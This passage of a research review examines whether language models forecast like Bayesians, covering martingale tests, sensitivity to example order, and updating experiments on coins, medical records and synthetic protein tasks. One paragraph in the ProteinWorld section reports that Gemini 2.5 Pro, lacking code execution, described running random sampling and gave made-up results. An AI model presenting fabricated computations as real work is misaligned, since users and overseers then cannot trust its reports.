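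Forecasts can settle without reflecting any belief. A program could give a few arbitrary answers and from then on copy one of its earlier answers at random. Once the copying starts, its average forecast for every later answer equals the mix of answers so far, so it satisfies the martingale property perfectly despite having no information about the question. If its first five answers came from Llama, it would reproduce Llama's ordinary forecasts on average. Llama's own results with five seeds were very close to this, as its accuracy matched that of ordinary questions to within 0.2 percentage points on every set.

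Kim and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes the settling. In their view, the list gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty, since its answers repeat when it is confident and vary when it is not. This account is reasonable, but it fits a model that merely imitates its list equally well. They also argue that seeding leaves the average settled forecast unchanged. That would follow if the seeds came from the same distribution as the first answers on an unseeded list. But the seeds come from a different prompt, the ordinary question, and an increase in accuracy from 50% to 78% shows that the average did change.

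A settled distribution may exist despite the early drift. *TabMGP* (2025) notes that the martingale property is sufficient but not necessary for forecasts to converge, so a rule that violates it can still have a well-defined limit. The reversal rule, for example, always settles at one half, but we can't infer from that limit what the rule forecast from the observed tosses.

Other experiments show how much a model's earlier answers can change its later ones. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same questions 30 times, either in separate chats or in one conversation. When asked for a random digit in separate chats, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time. Within one conversation, it chose each digit about 10% of the time. A martingale forecaster could not do this, because its average forecast for later answers would still favour 7. The change here clearly comes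 from feedback, since GPT-4o was balancing its list and had no belief about a correct digit.

The effect depended on the kind of question. On easy factual questions, the models gave the same correct answers in both settings. On hard ones, the share of GPT-4o's most frequent answer fell from 0.68 in separate chats to 0.39 in one conversation. Vo and colleagues suggest that a model can reconsider its answer during a conversation, which would support the view that repetition reveals uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. However, someone who asks the same question 30 times also seems to want a different answer, and a model may vary its answers for that reason alone.

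A better test would seed the list with answers in proportions that the researchers choose. If Llama normally gives option A a probability of 0.9, they could start its list with five B's. Forecasts that returned to 0.9 for A would suggest a belief that doesn't depend on the list, while forecasts that settled in favour of B would suggest copying. A Bayesian who took the seeds as evidence about the question would also move towards B, so the researchers would have to tell the model in the prompt that the seeds came from a random process. Kim and colleagues used only the model's own answers as seeds, so their results can't distinguish a stable belief from copying.

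### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a predictive resampling test on a frontier model newer than GPT-4. Kim and colleagues' models are more recent but much smaller than the leading systems. Filbry and colleagues studied the coherence of newer models, but used Dutch books and comparison with exact posteriors rather than predictive resampling.

The closest work on larger recent models, *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change as the model reasons in writing. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. A second model rated the degree of belief expressed at each step, and the score is the slope of a line relating the change in belief to the initial belief. On debates from an internet forum, the average slope was about 0.10 per step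 of reasoning, so the predicted change in belief is about 0.05 higher for a model that starts at 0.8 than for one that starts at 0.3. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject.

He and colleagues interpret this as entrenchment, a tendency to move towards whatever the model already believed. Random errors in the ratings would not explain the positive slope, because an initial rating that was too high by chance would tend to fall afterwards, which makes the slope negative. But a model that starts out too cautious and becomes more definite as it works through a problem would also have a positive slope. The result also concerns only how beliefs change during reasoning, when the model receives no new observations. It does not show whether the model's forecasts of future data agree with one another.

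*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) provides indirect evidence. It asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 draws from a named distribution, either all in one response or one at a time in separate requests. When the draws came in one response, the median model produced an acceptable sample for 7% of the 15 distributions, and the best model for 40%. With separate requests, ten of the eleven models failed on every distribution. If the models had the martingale property, later draws in a list would have the same average distribution as the first, so seeing earlier draws should not bring the list as a whole closer to the target. The lists did come closer than the separate draws, which suggests that these models adjust to what they have already produced, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

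Zhao and colleagues looked only at how well the draws matched a known target, so their results can't replace a test of how forecasts change along a list. Running Falck and colleagues' test on current models would be expensive but possible, since it needs only samples. GPT-4's chat interface labels text as coming from the user or the model, so Falck and colleagues had to make a new request for every draw and add the result to the user's data. Otherwise the labels would have distinguished the model's draws from the real data. Researchers would also have to prevent a current model from running code, because it could easily pass the coin test by calling a random-number generator, and the result would describe the program it wrote, not its own forecasts.

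## Does sensitivity to the order of examples rule out a prior?

Shuffling the examples in a prompt is a simpler check than predictive resampling. If a forecaster has a prior over sources that produce independent draws, the order of the examples can't affect its forecast, because the likelihood is a product, which is the same in any order. A transformer processes its prompt as a sequence with positions, and shuffling the examples often changes its forecasts. This looks like a direct objection to the Bayesian account.

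### Shuffled prompts

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four labelled review snippets and tried all 24 possible orders. The models classified new reviews with above 85% accuracy for some orders and about 50%, which is chance, for others. With most of the bad orders, the models gave far too many reviews the same label. Correcting for this bias raised accuracy but left a large spread between orders.

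Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested whether models give all examples equal weight. They swapped the labels in half of the examples in each prompt, so that "positive" meant negative. Some prompts began with the correctly labelled half, some with the swapped half, and some alternated between the two labellings. LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models tended to follow whichever labelling came closer to the question.

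More recent models are still sensitive to order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested ten sets of examples, each in ten orders, on classification, mathematics and knowledge tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same examples and 2.3 across different sets of examples, so reordering the examples mattered almost as much as replacing them. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the spread across orders fell from 2.2 points for the smallest model to 1.2 for the largest tested, which has 7 billion weights. GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model in the study, had a spread of 2.3 points, more than most of the open models.

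Adding examples makes their order matter less on some tasks and more on others. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that order mattered less in classification as the number of examples grew. When the examples were worked solutions to reasoning problems, order mattered more as their number grew, both in an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B, and in a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. They tried only five orders in each condition, so each estimate of how much results varied with order is rough.

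Accuracy is a poor measure of how far a forecast moves, because a shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the model's answer while a shift from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured loss instead, on classification and regression tasks, and found a standard deviation across orders of about 11% of the average loss, which it describes as relatively minor.

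### Order as evidence

An exact Bayesian may have good reason to take order into account. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, write out the forecast for a prior over Markov chains. Suppose a forecaster starts with uniform priors over the chance of heads after a head and the chance of heads after a tail. The sequences HHTT and HTHT each have two heads and two tails, and both end in tails. In HHTT, the first tail is followed by another tail, so the forecast of heads on the next flip is 1/3. In HTHT, the first tail is followed by a head, so the forecast is 2/3.

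The order sensitivity in the experiment by Kossen and colleagues may not rule out a prior. Twenty correct labels followed by twenty swapped ones would be extremely unlikely if each label were swapped at random. A forecaster whose prior allows the labelling rule to change should conclude that it did change, and follow the recent examples. Lists on the web are also often alphabetical, ranked or chronological, so order carries some information in the text a base model is trained on.

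The results of Lu and colleagues are harder to explain as inference from the order of the examples. One order gave an accuracy of 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest, although both had learned from the same text. If the models were using order as evidence about the task, roughly the same orders should help both. Much of their sensitivity to order therefore looks like error specific to each network.

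### The cost of using one order

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, rewritten in 2026), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that shuffling the examples changes forecasts, and ask how much log loss this adds when the order of the data carries no information. Five of the six authors work at the company Hassana Labs.

Let b(y) be the Bayesian forecast for an outcome y, q_g(y) the model's forecast after seeing the examples in order g, and q̄(y) the average of the model's forecasts over all orders. If the Bayesian forecast is right, the model's expected excess loss with order g is

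KL(b ‖ q_g) = Σ b(y) × ln(b(y) / q_g(y))

Adding and subtracting ln q̄(y) inside the sum, and then averaging over orders, gives

average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

J = Σ b(y) × [ln q̄(y) − average of ln q_g(y)]

KL(b ‖ q̄) is the excess loss of the order-averaged forecast. J is the expected extra loss from using a single order instead of the average. J is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

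Suppose that the Bayesian forecast of heads is 0.5 and that a model gives 0.7 with one order of the examples and 0.3 with the other. Each forecast has an excess loss of

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 0.087 nats

The average forecast is exactly 0.5 and has no excess loss, so the whole 0.087 nats comes from sensitivity to order. A model that gave 0.72 and 0.68 would forecast about as badly, with an expected excess loss of about 0.088 nats, but order would account for only 0.001 nats of that.

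The split holds for any set of forecasts and any b that doesn't depend on order, so it is not evidence that a model is Bayesian. It changes the question from whether order matters to how much it matters, which experiments have to answer.

### Coin data and Qwen2.5

Chlon and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on coin results written as 0s and 1s. They compared the models with a Bayesian predictor that adds half a result of each kind to the counts, a slight variation on Laplace's rule. After 256 results, the smaller model's loss on the next result was 0.020 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and the larger model's was 0.011 bits higher. With four possible symbols instead of two, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

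These losses are small, but an exact Bayesian's own loss is much smaller. After 256 tosses, not knowing the coin's bias adds only about 1/(2 × 256) nats, or 0.003 bits, per toss to a Bayesian's loss. With the models' excess loss added to this, the smaller model predicts roughly as well as an exact Bayesian who has seen 30 tosses, and the larger model roughly as well as one who has seen 50. The smaller model's forecasts were off by about 4 percentage points on average, and the largest error that Chlon and colleagues list is 24 points.

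The headline figures also describe a modified forecast. Chlon and colleagues restrict the model's probabilities to the possible symbols, then mix 99% of the result with 1% of a uniform distribution. For a coin, this mixing keeps every forecast at or above 0.005. It can add at most 0.0145 bits to the loss, but it can hide a serious error. If the Bayesian probability of an outcome is 0.01 and the model gives it 0.0001, the excess loss is 0.052 bits without the mixing and 0.003 bits with it. Chlon and colleagues say that the modified forecast is not evidence about the model's own probabilities.

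They also compared the order-averaged forecasts with two simple alternatives: the raw frequency of each symbol so far and Laplace's rule. For Qwen2.5-7B on coin data, they obtained these results:

| Results in prompt | Distance from Bayesian forecast (bits) | Extra distance from raw frequency | Extra distance from Laplace's rule | Probability on 0 or 1 before restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
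| 4 | 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.017 | 90.7% |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 98.6% |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 99.8% |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 99.96% |

With few results, the model is clearly closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency. After four heads, the raw frequency gives tails a probability of zero, and the distance stays finite only because of the floor. Any forecast that still allows for tails will be far from it. The comparison therefore shows that the model hedges sensibly when it has little data. It is much weaker evidence about which prior the model has, because Laplace's rule, which is Bayesian with a uniform prior, fits the model almost as well. With 256 results, where Chlon and colleagues report their smallest losses, all three predictors give nearly the same forecast, so the data can't show which one fits best.

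The last column matters most for short prompts. After four results, the model assigns 9.3% probability to tokens other than 0 and 1. This adds 0.14 bits to its loss on the next symbol, and the distances in the table don't include this increase.

The order-averaged forecast seems to be much better than a typical single-order forecast. After 256 results, it is 0.002 bits from the Bayesian forecast, while single orders have an excess loss of 0.020 bits. Chlon and colleagues calculate the two figures with the KL divergence in opposite directions, but the direction usually makes little difference for forecasts this close. If that holds here, order accounts for roughly nine tenths of the model's excess loss on this task, which fits the phrase "in expectation" in their title.

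The results are weaker on a harder task, predicting a digit that depends linearly on one or two other digits. With 100 examples, Qwen2.5-7B had an excess loss of 0.13 bits with one input and 0.32 bits with two, and the larger model did no better.

Nobody knows the correct Bayesian forecast for ordinary question answering, but Chlon and colleagues could still measure how much averaging over orders helps. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss by 0.002 nats. When they shuffled passages of evidence in a prompt instead, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. The 0.104 figure is larger than the extra loss in the example with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3, so the loss from order is not always small.

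### A low loss without a prior

Chlon and colleagues concede that language models are not exact Bayesian forecasters for exchangeable data, and that the failures Falck and colleagues found with the martingale test are real. They argue that a model can still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian. Their coin results support this for long prompts, and that level of accuracy may be enough for someone who wants good forecasts.

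If a model forecasts 0.7 or 0.3 depending on the arbitrary order of the same examples, no prior over independent draws can produce both forecasts. Averaging the forecasts over many orders avoids the conflict, but it isn't enough to establish that the model has a prior, because the average comes from running the model many times on shuffled prompts, which is not how people normally use a language model.

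Even the averaged forecasts may not come from a prior. Order-averaging removes a forecaster's dependence on the order of past items, but it doesn't make the forecasts for later items consistent with each other. For example, the reversal rule, which makes heads more likely after tails, ignores the order of past tosses. J is therefore zero at every step, but no prior over coins fits the rule's forecasts.

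*Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which averages each sequence's probability over all orders of its items. The reversal rule gives HHT a probability of 0.125 and THH 0.167, and averaging replaces both with 0.153. The paper defines the "KL gap" as the loss from using the original probabilities instead of the averaged ones, and treats a model with zero gap as implicitly Bayesian. This measure detects the reversal rule's failure. But short sequences can be exchangeable without a prior, so a zero gap over a few items doesn't prove that the model has one.

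### Exchangeability by design

Some researchers have tried to build networks whose predictions don't depend on the order of the examples. Ye and Namkoong designed an "Exchangeable Transformer" for regression problems. It has no position information, combines each input and its target into a single token, and uses a special attention mask to control which tokens can draw on which others. They compared it with a small version of GPT-2, to which they applied two milder remedies: shuffling the training data, and penalising differences between the forecasts for the next item and the one after.

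The Exchangeable Transformer, with 0.2 million weights, did far better than GPT-2, with 9 million, on sequences longer than those in training. The posterior estimated from its generated continuations was also much closer to the exact one. Removing GPT-2's position information helped considerably too. But the Exchangeable Transformer's design did not guarantee an accurate posterior. When it was trained on sequences of eight examples, the KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.08 for problems with one input variable and 6.2 for problems with eight. Training on sequences of 128 examples reduced the eight-variable figure to 0.19.

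A follow-up from the same group, *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a gap in the theory. It proved that such masks keep the order of past items from affecting the next forecast but do not guarantee the martingale property, so the network may still have no prior. In its counterexample, the first two results are each 1 with probability 2/3, and the third is 0 with a probability equal to the share of 1s so far. After an initial 1, the chance of a 0 is 1/3 for the second result but 5/6 for the third, even though the order of past results never affects the next forecast. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) describes a newer network whose design also makes the order of the data irrelevant without guaranteeing that its forecasts are consistent with one another.

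Mittal and colleagues also found that the special mask didn't help in practice. They compared it with the standard mask, which lets each item draw only on earlier ones, using data from Gaussian processes. The two performed about equally well at the lengths used in training. The standard mask was about 10% better on longer sequences, needed up to 20% less training data and took less computation to run. This conflicts less with Ye and Namkoong's results than it seems to, because Ye and Namkoong used GPT-2 for comparison, a much larger network with a different design, whereas Mittal and colleagues compared one mask with another.

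Training on exchangeable data can remove most of the sensitivity without any special design. Chlon and colleagues trained five small transformers on coin tosses, one without position information and four with different ways of encoding it. Shuffling the tosses had no effect beyond rounding error on the model without position information, and only a tiny effect on the other four. Averaged over orderings, all five had an excess loss of about 0.002 bits per toss. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly reports that, on a classification task with a known prior, a transformer with a standard mask stayed close to the exact Bayesian forecast whatever the order of its 20 examples.

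A general language model can't ignore order altogether, because the meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words. Chlon and colleagues tried a compromise with Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at the beginning of each example so that the model could still read the words within each example in order. On exchangeable data, this reduced the variance across orders of the examples by a factor of 21 and increased the loss by 0.02 nats. On a task in which the first example had a special role, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

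A model with a prior over both exchangeable and ordered sources would use the order of examples only when the source is ordered. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) found signs of this in models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of earlier trials carried no information. The fine-tuned models' forecasts hardly changed across 50 random orders of those trials. The same models used the order of trials in experiments where it helped to predict the next choice.

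## Do models update on evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

The order of the examples in a prompt often shouldn't affect a forecast, but their content should, and Bayes' rule determines by how much. For two rival claims, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of an infection, which is odds of 1 to 4. A test comes back positive, and a positive result is six times as likely with the infection as without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by six, giving posterior odds of 6 to 4, or a 60% probability of infection. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so researchers often measure an update as a change in log odds. Here the correct change is ln 6, or about 1.79.

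Researchers judge a language model's updating by two standards. For the first, they obtain a prior, likelihoods and a posterior from the model and check whether these satisfy Bayes' rule. For the second, they compare the model's posterior with a correct answer that they compute themselves. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose the correct prior is 20% and the true likelihood ratio is 2 to 1, which makes the correct posterior 33%. A model that gives a prior of 20%, a ratio of 6 to 1 and a posterior of 60% meets only the first standard, because its ratio is too high. If it gives the same prior and ratio but a posterior of 33%, it meets only the second, because its own numbers imply 60%.

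### Coin flips

The correct probabilities for coin flips are easy to compute. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested open models with up to 12 billion weights. They gave each model 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. When they added a sentence stating how often the coin lands on heads, the base models mostly still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, whatever the stated figure.

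Gupta and colleagues treat the initial lean towards heads as a biased prior over the coin's chance of heads. A single forecast shows only the average of such a prior. The lean may also be reasonable as a forecast of text, if writers mention heads more often than tails. The models' failure to use the stated figure is harder to justify, because that figure should outweigh any ordinary belief about coins.

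The models responded better to examples. Three flips in the prompt brought their forecasts much closer to the coin's true chance of heads, though a gap remained even after 100 flips. To study how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues listed 50 flips of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, then 50 of a coin with a 25% chance. They fitted the models' forecasts with a rule that keeps a count α of heads and β of tails, and forecasts heads with probability α/(α + β). Before adding each new flip, the rule multiplies both counts by a discount γ. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin that never changes, and lowering γ gives old flips less weight.

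The table gives the best-fitting discount for the models without instruction tuning. The other two columns follow from the discount and describe how the rule would behave over a long sequence of fair flips.

| Model | Discount γ | Weight on the latest flip | Typical swing of the forecast around 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 67% | 36 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% | 29 points |
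| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% | 21 points |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% | 13 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% | 13 points |

For comparison, after 100 fair flips, an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior would typically give forecasts about 5 percentage points from 50%, and they would keep getting closer. With γ = 0.5 and starting counts of one each, the fitted rule is the same as the halfway rule, which passes the martingale test but doesn't correspond to any prior over fixed coins. Gemma-2-2B comes very close to the halfway rule.

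Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most of their errors come from bad starting priors. This conclusion is too generous, given the fitted discounts. A Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also discount old flips, and in this experiment the coin did change, so the figures for Phi-2 and Llama are defensible. But it is hard to think of a sensible belief about coins that would give the latest flip two thirds of the weight. Gupta and colleagues do say they are asking only whether the forecasts behave in a Bayesian way, not whether the models are explicitly Bayesian.

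*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on seven instruction-tuned models with between 3 and 70 billion weights. It used coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads and compared each forecast with Laplace's rule over 100 flips. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models also gave visibly different forecasts depending on whether the flips arrived one per message or all in one prompt.

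In another of their tasks, the models saw a user's film ratings, inferred which of four types of user had produced them, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but they did not reliably use it to predict the rating. A Bayesian would always use what it had inferred about the type, because its posterior over types determines its forecast of the rating.

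### Consistency with the model's own numbers

Most questions have no agreed prior, so researchers have to use the model's own. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues did this for base models from five families in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). In one example, the prior odds come from the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after the words "My favourite author is". The likelihoods are the probabilities of "social observers" after "I prefer reading", when the prompt also names one of the two writers. The posterior odds come from the probabilities of the two names when the statement about social observers comes before "My favourite author is". The researchers ran the model separately for each quantity.

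For each pair of options, Bayes' rule requires the log odds to change by the log of the likelihood ratio. Imran and colleagues define a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient as the correlation between this expected change and the observed one. They computed it over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation, in ten categories. The table compares a small and a large model from each family.

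| Family | Weights (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope of observed against expected | Updates in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.0 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
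| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. This is good evidence that larger base models are more coherent in this sense, at least up to 15 billion weights. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. A perfectly consistent model would have a slope of 1, and every model's slope was well below that. With the largest Qwen model's slope of 0.48, evidence of 6 to 1 would act like evidence of about 2.4 to 1, and the patient's probability of infection would rise from 20% to 37% instead of 60%. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also lower the slope, so the models may underreact slightly less than this. Even so, about a quarter of this model's updates went in the wrong direction.

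The string distribution does not guarantee this consistency. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the ratio between the probabilities of two texts that name the author first and then give the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio for texts that give the evidence first. These are different texts, so the chain rule doesn't connect their probabilities. A coefficient above zero therefore reflects something the models learned. However, a perfect model of human writing might not score exactly 1, because people may mention different things depending on which sentence comes first.

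Whether larger models update better depends on how updating is measured. In the coin experiments, Gupta and colleagues found that the largest Pythia model was mostly further from the correct forecasts than the smaller ones, but Imran and colleagues give it a much higher coherence coefficient than the small Pythia model in the table. Earlier researchers had found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suggest that this was because the earlier researchers measured the size of the errors, which can penalise models that make more confident predictions.

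Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, measured the errors and found large ones. They showed the model a random part of each of 767 medical records from a diabetes dataset, such as the patient's number of pregnancies and blood glucose level, and asked it to answer "T" (true) or "F" (false) on whether the patient was diabetic. They took the probability of "T" relative to "F" as the prior. They then revealed the remaining measurements in a second message and obtained a posterior in the same way. They also used the model's likelihoods for the new measurements to compute the posterior that its prior implied.

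The average squared difference between the two posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent of seven instruction-tuned models, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 24 percentage points for Llama and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least consistent. The abstract reports an average difference of up to 30%, which can be compatible with the 50-point figure because squaring gives more weight to the largest gaps.

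For every model except GPT-4o, the direct posterior also predicted the diagnosis worse than the prior did, even though it used more measurements. A forecaster with accurate probabilities would predict better, on average, with more information. Some of the inconsistency may come from the likelihoods, since it is hard to estimate the probability of a whole set of measurements for a diabetic patient. But bad likelihoods can't explain the worse predictions, because the models gave the direct posteriors without using the stated likelihoods.

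Models with greater general ability did not reliably do better on this task. Llama predicted the diagnosis more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model overall. However, the seven models ranked almost the same by consistency as by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96.

### How the questions affect the answers

In some experiments, models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also stated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery. Each of the 840 sessions was a single conversation. The models' posteriors were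 close to those that Bayes' rule gives from their own priors and likelihoods.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's answer could be nearly right without depending on its prior. In at least 99% of the sessions, the models' estimate of the share of nurses who perform surgery was exactly 0%, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the posterior 100%, whether the prior was 10% or 90%.

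The order of the questions also mattered. When Claude stated the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 100%. When it gave its prior and posterior first, the median posterior was 95%. With the likelihoods first, the prompt already contained Claude's statement that no nurses perform surgery, so the conclusion followed directly. Asking for the terms of Bayes' rule can therefore create some of the consistency the experiment is meant to measure. Imran and colleagues avoided this by obtaining each quantity separately.

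Measured inconsistency also depends on how closely the probabilities a model states match whatever it relies on when it answers. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying how models defer to users, uses "belief" only for the probabilities a model reports and does not assume that they correspond to an internal state.

### When an inconsistent update predicts better

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested several ways for a model to update its stated probabilities on evidence. They measured each one's "information processing gap", its deviation from a Bayesian update. According to Filbry and colleagues, the method computes the KL divergence between the model's posterior over four fixed hypotheses and the posterior implied by its own priors and likelihoods. Some ways produced nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to follow a learned heuristic, and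 these often led to better task results than exact Bayesian updates did.

The measure draws on a result by the statistician Arnold Zellner, who showed that Bayes' rule is the only way to update that loses none of the information in the prior and the likelihood. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that losing information in this sense means departing from the prior and likelihood rather than from the truth. Such a departure can help if the likelihood is wrong.

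Suppose a model assigns the infection test a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1 when the true ratio is 2 to 1, and always changes its log odds by half as much as its own likelihoods require. It gives a posterior of 38%, while its own likelihoods imply 60% and the correct answer is 33%. The inconsistent answer of 38% has an expected excess log loss of about 0.005 nats, compared with about 0.145 nats for the consistent answer of 60%.

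Chen and colleagues conclude that the language models have misspecified probabilistic models of the world, meaning that their priors or likelihoods are wrong. That follows if the numbers a model states are the ones it uses. But the model may have learned to get good answers directly from evidence while being bad at reporting likelihoods, much as an experienced doctor might diagnose well without being able to say how common a symptom is among healthy people. The stated likelihoods would then poorly describe what the model has learned, and we could infer little about its forecasts from their failure on the task.

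Pal and colleagues found the opposite on the diabetes records, where the posterior computed by Bayes' rule predicted the diagnosis better than the direct one for six of their seven models. So neither method is always better, and the better choice presumably depends on whether a model is worse at estimating likelihoods or at combining them in a particular task.

### Updating with reasoning and code

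In the experiments on coins, authors and diabetes, the researchers read the probabilities of a model's immediate answer. Many current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Filbry and colleagues tested how much this helps on two tasks, one for each standard.

The first task, a game of 20 Questions about animals, tests consistency. After each answer, the model judged how well each animal on a list fitted all the answers so far, and the program turned these judgements into a posterior. For the reference posterior, the model answered each question separately for each animal, and the program multiplied the probabilities it gave to the observed answers. If a model gives the observed answers to three questions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for an otter and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for a seal, the products are 0.648 and 0.243. If these were the only two animals left, the otter's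 posterior should be 73%.

The second task, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer. A program generates eight classes of protein, the distributions of their attributes, and six experiments that reveal something about the attributes. The prompt gives the model the prior, all the distributions and the results so far. In the simple version, a formula gives the exact posterior. In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another in complicated ways and no such formula exists, so Filbry and colleagues approximated the posterior with many random samples.

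Without reasoning, all five open models they tested diverged considerably from the reference after only a few observations in both tasks. By the end, the models gave the true animal or protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian who chose its own questions or experiments. One small example with four proteins, equal prior probabilities and a single measurement of −1.4657 shows the typical error of the stronger models. These are the posteriors of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google:

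| Protein | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xylocorein | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.357 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Without reasoning, the model ranked the proteins correctly and ruled out the right two. But the measurement favours Xylocorein over Nebulase by about 29 to 1, and the model responded as if the ratio were less than 2 to 1.

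With reasoning, the models nearly matched the exact posterior on simple ProteinWorld problems, regardless of how many experiments they had seen. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short. In 20 Questions, all three reasoning models improved, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The 20 Questions comparison is less clean because Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for the models without reasoning and stated probabilities for the models with it. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) also found that extended reasoning was the main factor in how well models drew inferences, but did much less to improve their choice of what evidence to gather.

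Reasoning alone was not enough for the hard version. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one example with four proteins and two experiments:

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |

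In the first column, the model correctly identified random sampling as necessary. It could not run code, but it described drawing the samples anyway and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used too crude an approximation and assigned zero probability to two proteins whose combined probability was 42%. A Bayesian could never correct this error, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. When the model could run code, it wrote a correct sampling program, and its estimates were within about one percentage point of the reference for every protein.

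### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement would remain even if every researcher had tested the same model. If they had all tested the model that changes its log odds by exactly half of what its own likelihoods require, Imran and colleagues would give it a perfect coherence coefficient of 1, because its observed updates are proportional to the expected ones. Pal and colleagues would find a gap of 22 points in the infection example. Chen and colleagues would find an information processing gap, and might also find that the model did better on the task because of the gap. Filbry and colleagues might find no error if the model could reason in writing.

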